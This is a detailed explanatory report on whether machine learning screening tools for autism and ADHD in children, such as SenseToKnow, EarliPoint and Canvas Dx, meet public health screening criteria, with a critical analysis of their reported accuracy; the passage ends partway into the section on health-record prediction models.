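# Standards for Deploying Machine Learning Screening Tools for Autism and ADHD in Children

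## Screening, diagnosis and the criteria for a screening programme

Autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) are developmental conditions that appear in childhood. Autistic children have difficulty with social interaction or communication and show restricted interests or repetitive behaviour. Children with ADHD are inattentive, hyperactive or impulsive enough to disrupt their lives at home, at school or with friends. Some children have both conditions, and severity varies widely within each. Diagnosis often comes late. Clinicians can identify autism accurately by 24 months of age, but the average age at diagnosis in the United States is 47 months (Emovon, Driggers-Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding end-user contexts and identifying design preferences*).

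Researchers have tried to close that gap with machine learning models, which learn patterns from past cases and then score new children. The inputs include tablet video of a toddler's face, eye movements, a parent's answers to a questionnaire, and medical records. Many of these models separate diagnosed from undiagnosed children well in published studies. Offering one to every child in a country is a much larger step, because the model would become part of a screening programme. Such a programme systematically offers a test to people about whom no concern has been raised, and includes the diagnosis, support and quality checks that follow. Public health bodies judge screening programmes against written criteria that cover more than accuracy.

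### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

No blood test or brain scan can diagnose autism or ADHD. A clinician asks about the child's development, watches how the child behaves, gathers accounts from people who see the child elsewhere, and compares this information with published criteria, usually those in DSM-5 (the American Psychiatric Association's manual) or ICD-11 (the World Health Organization's classification). The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) tells parents in *If Autism is Suspected, What's Next?* (2025) that a child with suspected autism needs a full evaluation.

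In England, clinical guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) restrict ADHD diagnosis to specialist psychiatrists, paediatricians and other professionals trained in diagnosing ADHD. They need a full clinical and psychosocial assessment, a developmental and psychiatric history, and reports from observers. Symptoms must occur in two or more important settings and cause at least moderate impairment. NICE tells clinicians not to diagnose from a rating scale or observational data alone.

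Developers measure a test against a reference standard, the assessment or record that they take as the true answer. For autism and ADHD, that standard is a clinician's judgement or a database record of one, and practice varies. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*, examined the records of US eight-year-olds whom services had identified as autistic, and found a named autism test for 93.5% of the children in Puerto Rico and 24.7% in New Jersey. Thapar (2026), in *Overdiagnosis of ADHD*, compares ADHD with blood pressure because the risk of bad outcomes rises along the whole range of symptom severity, with no clear point at which it starts. The cutoff for diagnosing ADHD is therefore partly a convention, and a model trained on diagnoses learns that convention.

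### How many children have each condition

Prevalence is the share of the tested group that has the condition. The most quoted US figure for autism, 1 in 31, comes from a report by Shaw and colleagues for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They counted 8,854 autistic children among 274,857 eight-year-olds at 16 sites in 2022, or 32.2 per 1,000. The rate was 49.2 per 1,000 for boys and 14.3 for girls. Across sites, the rate ranged from 9.7 in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 in California, probably more because of differences in who gets assessed than differences in the children themselves. A child counted as autistic if the records contained a diagnostic statement, eligibility for special education on grounds of autism, or a diagnostic code. Only 34.6% of the autistic children whose records the team could examine had all three. The CDC cautions that 1 in 31 does not necessarily represent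 the whole country.

Estimates of autism prevalence vary considerably with the source of the data. *Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a 2026 review of genetic and environmental risk, gives US estimates for 2022 of 19.1 per 1,000 from special education records, 20.2 from claims to Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and 33.2 from a national survey of children's health.

*Association of Race/Ethnicity and Social Disadvantage With Autism Prevalence* (Roman-Urrestarazu, van Kessel and colleagues, 2021) analysed the school records of more than seven million pupils in England. The data were from 2017 and covered ages 5 to 19, and the study found 119,821 autistic pupils, a prevalence of 1.76% after adjustment for age and sex (Dattaro and Jeffrey-Wilensky, 2021, *Massive U.K. study finds racial and ethnic disparities in autism diagnoses*). The University of Cambridge gives a prevalence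 of 2.8% for boys and 0.65% for girls. The worldwide median across epidemiological studies since 2012 is about 1%, according to *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth*, a 2026 review that attributes the rise in recorded autism mainly to greater awareness, wider criteria and better access to assessment.

ADHD is more common than autism. According to the consultancy Carnall Farrar's *ADHD Review* (2026), the interim report of England's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) found that about 5% of children have ADHD and that this share is broadly stable. The review's terms of reference (2025) cite a NICE estimate of 3 to 5% for people of all ages. These are estimates of how many people have ADHD, diagnosed or not. The US and English autism figures count only children whom a service has already identified, so they miss autistic children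 who have not been assessed.

### Four uses for a score

In machine learning papers, the term "screening tool" often refers to a model intended for any of at least four different jobs.

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening, defines population screening in *UK NSC: evidence review process* as a national programme that actively invites a group chosen by age or sex. It also recognises targeted screening, for people at raised risk. For ADHD, these might be children born preterm or those with a diagnosed parent or sibling, two of the groups in which NICE expects ADHD to be more common. The committee distinguishes both kinds of screening from ordinary care, in which a clinician tests someone who already has symptoms.

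A clinic with a long waiting list can use a model to help decide which children referred by a doctor or school should be seen sooner. It can also use one as a diagnostic aid, to help a clinician decide whether a child suspected of having autism or ADHD has the condition. Since 2024, NICE has included QbTest, a computer task that measures attention and movement, as an option for helping to diagnose ADHD in people aged 6 to 17.

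Prediction is the fourth job. A health-record model estimates a child's chance of a later diagnosis from data already in medical records, and Emovon and colleagues cite work in which such a model produced useful scores by 30 days of life. Researchers cannot check the score against an assessment on the same day, so they wait to see whether a diagnosis appears in the record. That depends on the family's access to a specialist as well as on the child.

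One instrument can serve more than one of these purposes. New autism tools are usually compared with M-CHAT-R/F, the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers, Revised with Follow-Up, a parent questionnaire with a follow-up interview for children who score positive. In *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (2016), the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that grades preventive care, discusses it mainly as a screening test but says clinicians may also use it to follow up a parent's concern. Its accuracy in children whose parents have raised a concern does not indicate its accuracy in children screened without one.

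### How researchers measure accuracy

Suppose a service tests 1,000 toddlers, of whom 30 are autistic, close to the US rate. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of children with the condition whom the test flags, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Specificity is the share of children without the condition whom the test does not flag, here 873 of 970, or 90%. Both are calculated from the columns of the table, but a parent who has just received a result needs the predictive values, which are calculated from the rows. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged children who have the condition, here 24 of 121, or 20%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged children who do not have it, here 873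 of 879, or 99.3%. A high NPV is easy to achieve when a condition is uncommon, and even a test that flagged nobody would have an NPV of 97% in this group.

Authors easily mix up these denominators. Emovon and colleagues write that about a quarter of children who screen negative on M-CHAT-R/F later receive an autism diagnosis. At that rate, about 220 of the 879 unflagged toddlers above would be autistic, but the whole group contains only 30 autistic children. The figure presumably has a different denominator.

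Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the developer picks a cut-off above which a child is flagged. Lowering the cut-off catches more autistic children but also flags more children without autism, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. To describe a model without choosing a cut-off, researchers report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random child with the condition above a random child without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The 30 autistic and 970 other toddlers make 29,100 possible pairs, and a model with an AUC of 0.76 ranks about 22,100 of them correctly. The AUC alone does not determine how many families would get a false alarm, because that also depends on the cut-off and on prevalence.

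### From Wilson and Jungner to the UK criteria

In 1968 the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* by Max Wilson, a British government doctor, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. Screening had become technically easy, and they proposed ten principles for deciding when it was worth doing. The condition should be an important problem, and doctors should understand its course and be able to recognise it at an early stage. There should be a suitable test that people will accept, an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost of finding cases should be in balance with spending on medical care as a whole, and the search should be continuous.

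The UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme*, which lists that book among its sources, contains 20 criteria in five groups. It keeps most of Wilson and Jungner's principles. The largest addition is a call for high-quality randomised trials showing that the whole programme reduces mortality or morbidity. Wilson and Jungner did not call for trials of screening itself. The committee also wants benefits to outweigh harms such as overdiagnosis (a diagnosis that meets the formal criteria but brings the child no net benefit), along with quality standards and information that lets people make their own choice.

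Reviewers judge each criterion as met, not met or uncertain. In *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026), the committee warns that a promising test or technology is not enough on its own, because a programme tests many healthy people, most of whom would never have developed the condition.

### What a model would have to show

**The condition.** Criterion 1 covers the condition's importance and natural history. The committee already regards autism as an important health issue. Its natural history is harder to establish, and the UK's reviewers have doubted how stable an early autism diagnosis is. A developer could help by following flagged toddlers to school age and reporting how many keep the diagnosis. The idea of a hidden early stage does not fit ADHD well, because impairment is part of the definition. A four-year-old with a high score and no impairment does not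 have ADHD and may never develop it. Two of the 20 criteria, one in this group and one in the next, concern genetic mutations and do not apply to these models.

**The test.** The committee wants a test that is "simple, safe, precise and validated". For a model, precision means that the same child gets nearly the same score on another day or another make of tablet. Validation has to include external validation, which tests the finished model on children from a place or period not used to build it. The committee also wants an agreed cut-off and a known distribution of scores in the target population, which scores from a specialist clinic cannot supply. Families have to find the whole process acceptable, from the recording or the search of their child's records to the way they receive the result. There also has to be an agreed policy for what happens when the tool flags a child.

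The US task force has been more concrete about accuracy. Its research plan, also titled *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (2021), set out to collect counts of true and false positives and negatives for tests given at 12 to 36 months of age. It excluded case-control studies, in which researchers recruit autistic and non-autistic children separately, which would rule out much of the machine learning literature on autism. The plan also excluded genetic, biomarker and imaging tests, but it is unclear whether a model that tracks a toddler's gaze counts as a biomarker test.

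Criterion 9 requires an effective intervention, with evidence that starting it before symptoms show leads to better outcomes than usual care. This is hard to meet for a model marketed on early detection, because its developers would need evidence about children like the ones it finds, whose parents had not yet noticed anything. The UK's reviewers found the evidence for early autism treatment weak. For a child with troublesome ADHD symptoms, NICE first suggests up to 10 weeks of watchful waiting and an offer of group support for the parents. It advises against medication for children under five without a second specialist opinion. A child flagged very early would therefore have few treatments available.

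Accuracy studies, however large, cannot satisfy criterion 11, which calls for a trial of the programme itself. Such a trial has to compare children in places or clinics that screen with children in those that do not. In 2016 the US task force suggested one workable design, a stepped-wedge trial, in which regions with low screening rates take up screening one after another and researchers compare children's education, behaviour and IQ at age six. Where screening aims only to provide information for an informed choice, as with carrier screening for cystic fibrosis, the UK committee instead accepts high-quality trials showing that the test measures risk accurately. Autism screening might qualify on that ground, since a family may simply want to know, but criterion 9 limits this argument because the committee will not consider a programme that offers no prospect of benefit to the child screened.

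**Implementation.** The remaining criteria concern the health service more than the test. Staff and facilities for diagnosis should be in place before screening starts, and the committee expects planners to have considered alternatives, which here would include hiring more assessors. England is far from having this capacity for ADHD. Carnall Farrar reports that the waiting list for children's assessments grew from about 21,000 in 2019 to about 270,000 in 2025. In the invented example above, a service would have to assess 121 toddlers to find 24 who are autistic. Clinicians in North Carolina told Emovon and colleagues that there were already delays after a positive screen because too few professionals could carry out the evaluations.

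Two of the implementation criteria raise particular problems for software. The committee wants a plan for monitoring the programme, but an update can change a model in a way that doesn't happen with a paper questionnaire, and device authorisation only partly covers such changes. The committee also wants planners to anticipate public pressure for greater sensitivity. A software cut-off is a setting, so it is easy to adjust it to raise sensitivity, but doing so leads to more referrals.

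### Who recommends what

The UK committee does not recommend screening for autism because, according to its *Autism* recommendation, no current test is good enough for the general population and nobody knows whether screening would improve children's long-term outcomes. After several reviews, the committee archived the topic and stopped reviewing it regularly, but it will reopen the topic if new evidence seems likely to significantly affect the recommendation.

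In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force concluded that the evidence was insufficient to weigh the benefits of autism screening against its harms for children aged 18 to 30 months with no raised concern. The task force calls this an "I" statement and stresses that it is neither for nor against screening. The statement still stands and is marked as having an update in progress, but the research plan for that update is more than five years old. HHS announced eight new task force members in September (*Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026). AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) reports that the November meeting was the first to take up recommendations since March 2025. Autism is not among the topics the article describes.

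The AAP recommends that paediatricians screen every child for autism at 18 and 24 months, in addition to routine developmental monitoring, and it endorses M-CHAT-R/F as a screening tool. However, in the surveys that the task force reviewed in 2016, fewer than 60% of clinicians screened, and Carr (2026), in *Most kids miss recommended screening for autism, speech delays*, describes implementation as still spotty.

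NICE has advised against universal ADHD screening in nursery, primary and secondary schools since 2008. It relies instead on professionals to know which groups are at higher risk and that girls often go unrecognised, and to refer a child when problems persist and cause at least moderate impairment.

### Why the bodies disagree

Much of the disagreement over autism screening is about whether it is enough to know that tests can identify autistic toddlers and that early behavioural treatment helped autistic children in trials. Critics of the task force's 2015 draft asked why it was not. The panel replied that all 26 randomised trials it had found of early intensive treatment enrolled children who already had a diagnosis. Many had been referred from specialist programmes and were older than the toddlers whom screening would identify. Children found by screening are also likely to have milder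 symptoms, and they may benefit less from treatment. The panel's objection is sound as a matter of evidence, but it doesn't settle what doctors should do in the meantime, when the AAP recommends screening.

The bodies also treat missing evidence differently. The UK committee's reviewers can mark a criterion "not met" when there is too little evidence to judge, so missing evidence counts against the programme. The US task force has a separate category for insufficient evidence and leaves the decision to the clinician. Both panels found much the same lack of evidence on long-term outcomes, but the UK reviewers recorded the criterion as not met, while the US task force recorded the evidence as insufficient.

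The task force and the UK committee differ on the test itself. The task force found adequate evidence that existing tools can detect autism. It cited a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 50% for the M-CHAT versions with a follow-up interview in two large US studies, even though many families dropped out between steps and there were no data on specificity. In its account of the UK position in 2016, the task force lists a lack of data on PPV among the committee's concerns.

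The bodies also differ in how they treat cost and in who has to act on their advice. The UK committee weighs the opportunity cost of a nationally run service, including every assessment that follows a flag. The US task force leaves cost out of its grades, although an A or B grade obliges most insurers to cover a service without a copay. It judged the harms of autism screening to be small, but noted that some treatment programmes take up to 40 hours a week of a family's time. The AAP is advising paediatricians about a questionnaire that takes 5 to 10 minutes at a visit the child is already making. Professional role does not fully explain the disagreement, since the American Academy of Family Physicians, whose members also see toddlers at routine visits, agreed with the task force that the evidence was insufficient.

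## Models that analyse a child's behaviour

Questionnaires such as M-CHAT-R/F depend on what parents notice and report. Researchers have tried to measure behaviour more directly by filming children or tracking their eye movements. Software turns the recording into measurements, such as the share of time the child spent looking at a person, and a model combines these into a score. Some tools also use answers from parents and clinicians.

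Arslan and Gül (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)*, searched seven databases for studies published since 2020 on AI screening tools for children up to age six. They found 16 tools of eight types, from eight countries. The table gives one example of each type, with the accuracy its developers reported.

| Type | Number of tools | Example | Sensitivity | Specificity |
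|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | 3 | EarliPoint, US, ages 16–30 months | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| Several inputs combined | 2 | Canvas Dx, US, ages 18–72 months | 98.4% | 78.9% |
| Computer analysis of video | 3 | Joint-attention model, South Korea, 95 children | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| Tablet or smartphone app | 2 | SenseToKnow, US, 475 children | 87.8% | 80.8% |
| Voice recording | 1 | Acoustic model, France, 108 children | 91% | Not reported |
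| Machine-scored questionnaire | 3 | CHAT-23 model, China, 371 children | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| Wearable sensor | 1 | Movement sensors, US, infants | Not reported | Not reported |
| Health records | 1 | Well-baby clinic model, Israel, 780,610 children | 75.0% | 81.0% |

The South Korean model has the best figures in the table, but its developers tested it on 95 children at one centre. Arslan and Gül warn against ranking the tools, because the highest accuracies came from small studies that compared typically developing children with children already diagnosed with autism. Such studies don't test any of the four uses for a score, since those two groups can be told apart without a model.

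All 16 tools were for autism or autism risk. The review found no comparably mature tool for ADHD alone in this age group. This is unsurprising because an ADHD diagnosis requires evidence from two or more settings, and a ten-minute recording in a clinic covers only one.

### From a recording to a score

*Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues, 2023) describes each step of a session with SenseToKnow, Duke University's tablet app for toddlers. The child sits on a parent's lap about 60 centimetres from an iPad on a tripod. The tablet plays short films while its front camera records the child at 30 frames a second. Some films are social, with people acting or talking, and others are not. An examiner standing behind the child calls the child's name three times. The child then plays a bubble-popping game on the screen. The whole session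 takes about ten minutes.

Computer vision software then finds the child's face in the video, with some human checking that it has the right face. In every frame, it locates 49 facial landmarks (fixed points on features such as the mouth and eyebrows) and estimates the angle of the head and the direction of gaze.

The software calculates 23 measures, 19 from the camera and four from the touchscreen game. Some are simple, such as the blink rate, the share of time the child faces the screen, and how quickly the child turns when called. Others take more calculation. In one film, two actors talk from opposite sides of the screen, and the software computes how closely the child's gaze follows their conversation. The software also uses multiscale entropy, a statistic that describes how complex the movements of the mouth, eyebrows and head are. The game measures include the number of bubbles popped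 per touch and how hard the child presses.

The 23 numbers go into a model built from decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no rules, such as whether the child faced the screen for more than a certain share of the time. Boosting adds the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The Duke team's models each used 100 trees, with no more than three rules in a row. When a measure is missing, perhaps because the child lost interest, the model uses its absence as information.

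The team trained the model on four-fifths of the children and used it to classify the remaining fifth, rotating until every child had a prediction from a model trained without that child's data. The team built 1,000 boosted-tree classifiers this way, reshuffling the children each time. A child's final score, between 0 and 1, is the share of the 1,000 classifiers that predicted autism.

The last step was to choose the cut-off. The team picked the one with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Random guessing scores 0, a perfect test scores 1, and SenseToKnow scored 0.69. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, whatever the prevalence. In a group of 1,000 toddlers of whom 30 are autistic, an extra point of sensitivity would detect less than one more autistic child on average, while an extra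 point of specificity would prevent about ten false positives. A screening service worried about its waiting list would probably choose a higher cut-off.

### What the Duke study found

The team tested SenseToKnow for population screening. Between December 2018 and March 2020, it invited the families of 754 toddlers attending routine well-child visits at four Duke primary care clinics. Of these, 214 declined, and 475 children aged 17 to 36 months completed the study. Forty-nine were autistic, and 98 had a developmental or language delay without autism. The share of autistic children, about 10%, was three times the US rate, and Perochon and colleagues acknowledge that parents with concerns may have been more willing to enrol.

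The reference standard for toddlers who scored positive on M-CHAT-R/F, or whose parent or doctor had a concern, was a full assessment by a psychologist who did not know the app's result. For everyone else, the team checked Duke's medical records for a diagnosis up to age four. A child whose autism nobody had noticed by then would count as neurotypical, meaning without autism or a delay.

The headline AUC of 0.90, sensitivity of 87.8% and specificity of 80.8% come from comparing the 49 autistic toddlers with the 328 neurotypical ones. This comparison leaves out the 98 toddlers with other delays, whom a paediatrician would also have to screen. Adding them to the non-autistic group lowered the AUC to 0.86, sensitivity to 81.6% and specificity to 80.5%. The app then flagged 40 of the 49 autistic children and 83 of the 426 others. It made errors most often on the children with delays, wrongly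 flagging about a quarter of them.

Even the headline version has a positive predictive value of 40.6% in this sample, or 8.8% after the paper's adjustment to a prevalence of about 2%. Sensitivity was similar for boys and girls and across racial groups, but specificity was much lower for Black children.

Much of the app's accuracy came from a few measures. Facing the screen alone identified 87.8% of the autistic toddlers, the same share as the full model, but it wrongly flagged about 112 of the 328 neurotypical children, compared with 63 for the full model. Head movement alone gave an AUC of 0.86, and the bubble game alone gave 0.58, little better than guessing. The app does not measure restricted and repetitive behaviour, one of the two groups of symptoms that define autism.

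Adding the M-CHAT-R/F score raised the AUC to 0.97, with sensitivity of 91.8% and specificity of 92.1%. This is the study's most impressive result, but it also needs the most caution because the questionnaire helped determine the labels that the combined model was meant to predict. The team had used M-CHAT-R/F to decide which toddlers to assess, and a toddler who scored positive could count as neurotypical only after an expert assessment. More persuasively, the app correctly classified all nine autistic toddlers who had scored negative on the questionnaire.

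### Older children, with and without ADHD

Many autistic children also have ADHD, and a tool that reacts to any restless or inattentive child would be a poor test for autism. In a commentary on SenseToKnow, Catherine Lord and a co-author asked whether such tools detect autism or developmental differences in general. Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children*, gave the SenseToKnow app to 183 children aged three to eight. Fifty-three were autistic, 48 had ADHD, 41 had both conditions and 41 had neither.

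The team compared the groups on each of the 23 measures, adjusting for age. After correction for multiple comparisons, autism was associated with 21 measures and ADHD with none. No measure differed between autistic children with and without ADHD. In direct comparisons, children with ADHD alone differed from neurotypical children mainly during the non-social films, when they moved their heads more and faced the screen less.

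These results are encouraging for the app as an autism tool, because ADHD did not hide the pattern associated with autism, but they suggest it would be of little use for detecting ADHD. The headline of Princeton Engineering's *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (2026) goes further than the study by Aikat and colleagues, which compared group averages and did not report how many individual children the app would classify correctly. The correlation between a child's gaze and the film's conversation averaged 0.31 in autistic children and 0.47 in children with ADHD. This gap is smaller than the spread within the autistic group, so many children in the two groups would have similar scores.

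All the children with autism or ADHD had already been diagnosed, so the study did not test any of the four uses. It also did not fully address the commentary's concern, because the groups differed in general developmental level. The team did not adjust for this difference because developmental level was so closely tied to autism in the sample.

The study also provides evidence on precision, which the UK National Screening Committee requires of a screening test. Ninety-four children used the app at least twice, usually about a week apart. The team measured agreement between sessions with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. Facing the screen during social films scored 0.74, but the share of time spent looking at the social side of the screen scored 0.43 and the delay in responding to a name scored 0.28. Those last two were the second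 and third most influential measures in the toddler model. Toddlers may behave differently from older children, and an average of many measures is steadier than any one of them, but a screening programme would need to know how often a toddler's overall result changes from week to week.

### Eye tracking

An eye tracker is dedicated hardware that records where a child looks. One of the simplest eye-tracking tests is GeoPref, from Karen Pierce's group at the University of California, San Diego. The child watches moving geometric patterns and moving social images on different parts of a screen. According to *Information and Communication Technologies to Support Early Screening of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a review, the test identifies toddlers as autistic if they spend more than 69% of the time looking at the patterns.

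Wen, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Large scale validation of an early-age eye-tracking biomarker*, evaluated the GeoPref eye-tracking test on 1,863 children aged 12 to 48 months. The group included autistic, delayed and typically developing children, some referred by people in the community and some reached through primary care, so the study came close to testing population screening. Specificity was 98% and sensitivity 17%. At those rates, if 30 of 1,000 toddlers were autistic, the test would find about five of the 30 and wrongly flag about 19 others.

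The low sensitivity is unsurprising. *The geometric preference subtype in ASD* (Moore, Wozniak and colleagues, 2018) describes a preference for geometric images in only a subset of autistic toddlers, who also have more severe symptoms. Wen and colleagues accordingly present the test as a way of detecting a subtype. A positive result might still be useful to a clinician, but a negative one gives almost no information about whether a child is autistic. This is a good reason to combine several behaviours, as SenseToKnow does.

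EarliPoint uses a richer measure of how toddlers watch videos of social scenes. Jones, Klaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement*, built and tested the measure in two studies with 1,089 children in total. In the discovery study, sensitivity was 81.9% and specificity 89.9%. Discovery studies tend to overestimate accuracy because researchers can fit the scoring to the children in the sample, so the team repeated the test with a separate group. There, sensitivity was 80.6% and specificity 82.3%. Sensitivity changed little, but the share of non-autistic children wrongly flagged rose from about 10% to 18%.

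*Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review of products authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a separate EarliPoint trial of 475 children, which found a sensitivity of 71.0% and a specificity of 80.7%. At that sensitivity, EarliPoint would miss almost three in ten autistic children. Its developers tested it as a diagnostic aid, so neither set of figures indicates how it would perform on toddlers whose development has raised no concern.

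Eye tracking also has practical limits. *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, another 2026 review, lists calibration, the child's cooperation, the choice of film, the hardware and the room among the factors that can affect a result, and recommends eye tracking as an addition to clinical diagnosis. Researchers are working on shorter tests, including one for Arabic- and English-speaking children in Qatar. *Development and Validation of a Short Version Eye‐Tracking Paradigm* (2026), the paper on that test, notes that children's gaze scores in the earlier American work varied with their social and cognitive development as well as with their diagnosis. Like SenseToKnow, eye tracking might therefore partly measure general development.

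### Canvas Dx and the children who get no result

Canvas Dx, made by Cognoa, uses a boosted-tree model to combine answers from a parent, trained analysts and the child's doctor. The parent answers a short questionnaire on a phone and uploads two home videos of the child, each between 90 seconds and five minutes long. The analysts watch the videos and fill in a form about the child's behaviour, work that SenseToKnow does with computer vision. The doctor answers a further 13 to 15 questions.

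The FDA (2025) regulates the tool as a diagnostic aid for children aged 18 to 72 months whose development already concerns a parent or professional. None of the studies described here tested it as a population screen.

Canvas Dx can return a positive, negative or indeterminate result for autism. An indeterminate result is an example of abstention, in which a model gives no answer because its score falls in an uncertain range between two cut-offs. Moving the cut-offs apart makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more children without an answer. For the main trial, Cognoa and the FDA agreed on a minimum positive predictive value (PPV) above 65% and negative predictive value (NPV) above 85%. The developers then tried different abstention rates that met these minimums.

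*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) reports that trial, which enrolled 711 children in six US states. Only 425 completed it, partly because the Covid-19 pandemic closed clinics. Specialists who did not know the device's result diagnosed autism in 122 of the 425. The device gave a positive or negative result for only 135 of the 425 children (31.8%). Among those 135, its sensitivity was 98.4% and its specificity 78.9%.

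Both figures leave out the 290 children without a result, 58 of whom were autistic. The device correctly identified 63 of all 122 autistic children, or 51.6%, and correctly ruled out autism in 56 of the 303 others, or 18.5%. Megerian and colleagues describe these lower figures as the sensitivity and specificity the device would have without the indeterminate option. That understates how the device would perform, because the calculation counts every child without a result as an error, and a model forced to answer would get some of them right. The lower figures are better understood as the share of children in each group whom the device classified correctly.

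The trial paper also reports that 91% of the children without a result had at least one neurodevelopmental condition. Its counts give the same rate for the whole trial (385 of 425 children), so the figure does not show that the device abstains more often on complicated cases.

SenseToKnow's accuracy also rises without the children who are hardest to classify. The Duke team recalculated accuracy for the 251 of 377 toddlers on whom its 1,000 classifiers almost all agreed, leaving out a third of the children. Specificity rose from 80.8% to 93.1% and sensitivity from 87.8% to 91.4%.

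Two more recent studies followed Canvas Dx in ordinary practice. The last two columns of the table count every child in each study, including those who got no result.

| Study | Children | Given a result | Reported sensitivity and specificity | Autistic children correctly identified | Other children correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megerian and colleagues, main trial | 425 | 31.8% | 98.4% and 78.9% | 63 of 122 | 56 of 303 |
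| Sohl and colleagues, primary care | 80 | 52.5% | 100% and 100% | 40 of 48 | 2 of 32 |
| Resnik and colleagues, specialist clinic | 28 | 78.6% | 94.1% and 80% | 16 of 19 | 4 of 9 |

*Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) reports a Cognoa-sponsored study with seven primary care doctors, all already trained in diagnosing autism. The device's perfect specificity depends on two children, because the other 30 of the 32 non-autistic children got no result. The doctors also saw the device's result before making their diagnosis, which makes agreement more likely. Still, families got an autism diagnosis in 39 days on average, while nearby specialist centres typically had waits of 180 to 264 days. Most of that gain may be due to the trained doctors, since they diagnosed or ruled out autism in all 80 children, including the 38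 for whom the device gave no result. Four of the seven doctors were unlikely to recommend the device in place of direct observation in such cases.

The newest figures, published in November 2026, are from a specialist clinic at Children's National Hospital in Washington, DC. Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026), in *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, call their study of 28 children preliminary, and their specificity estimate is based on only five non-autistic children who got a result. The specialists who made the final diagnoses knew the device's results. One clinician said the device had confirmed impressions without necessarily changing any diagnosis, and thought it might be more useful to less specialised colleagues.

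*Digital Mental Health* reports a larger set of results, from the first 254 prescriptions in routine use. The device gave a result for 63.0% of children, with a PPV of 92.4% and an NPV of 97.6%. More than half of the 254 children were autistic, compared with 29% in the main trial, and a higher prevalence raises the PPV even if the device is no better. Specialists made the reference diagnoses from the same questionnaires and videos the device used, so their judgement was not fully independent of it.

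The share of children who get a result has clearly risen since the main trial. Cognoa has adjusted the cut-offs to reduce abstention, but the mix of children also matters. Sohl and colleagues used the device with the earlier cut-offs, and it still gave a result to over half of their patients, 60% of whom were autistic. It seems to give positive results much more readily than negative ones. If so, it would abstain very often in a general population, where very few children are autistic.

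Newer versions divide indeterminate results into low, moderate and high. In the 261 children whom Cognoa used to set these bands, 5% of the low group, 25% of the moderate group and 35% of the high group were autistic. Since 26.8% of all the children in that dataset were autistic, a moderate result barely changes a doctor's estimate of whether a child is autistic. A low result is more informative and could help a clinic decide which children can wait, although none of these studies tested the device for that purpose.

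### Machine-scored questionnaires

Some researchers have kept the parent questionnaire and replaced only its scoring with a model. These models can find the few questions that matter most, which would make the form shorter and easier to translate. Developers usually intend the models for population screening, but much of the evidence for them is circular.

Q-CHAT-10 is a ten-question checklist for toddlers, and a score above three counts as positive. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* (Sollis, Wall and Washington, 2025) explains that in two widely available datasets, from New Zealand and Saudi Arabia, a child's label records whether the score passed that threshold, not a diagnosis made for the dataset. A model trained on these data therefore learns to reproduce a total from the answers that were added up to get it. The researchers cut the questionnaire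 to four questions and still reached AUCs of 0.95 and 0.98, which shows that four answers predict the ten-question total well but provides no evidence about autism.

Sollis and colleagues therefore tested their models on 252 Polish toddlers whose labels came from full clinical assessments. This is a much better check, but it isn't a test of population screening, because the children came from specialist centres and more than half were autistic. Measured performance can differ widely between the two kinds of label. In earlier work that the team cites, neural networks reached 100% sensitivity and 99% specificity on the New Zealand data, but 93% and 83% on the Polish data, which used clinical diagnoses and a longer version of the questionnaire.

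## Models that predict diagnosis from health and school records

Health-record models use information that clinics, insurers and schools already hold, whereas tools that film a child, track eye movements or question a parent need new data. A health service could therefore score every registered child, in principle without asking the parents. In *Predicting neurodevelopmental disorders using machine learning models and electronic health records*, Rajagopalan and Tammimies (2024) reviewed 32 studies of such models. Nearly half predicted autism and 28% predicted ADHD. Most had an AUC above 0.75 but a sensitivity below 75%, and larger studies did not clearly do better than smaller ones.

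### From records to a score

A developer first chooses the age at which the model will make its prediction, because the model may use only what is in the record by then. Engelhard, Henao and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Value of Early Autism Detection Models*, built separate autism models for six ages between 30 and 360 days, using records from Duke University's health system. The models used demographic details, diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results, medicines, vital signs and details of each visit, but not doctors' free-text notes. Clinics enter diagnoses and procedures as standard codes, largely for billing, so software can count entries for a newborn's jaundice or time on a ventilator.

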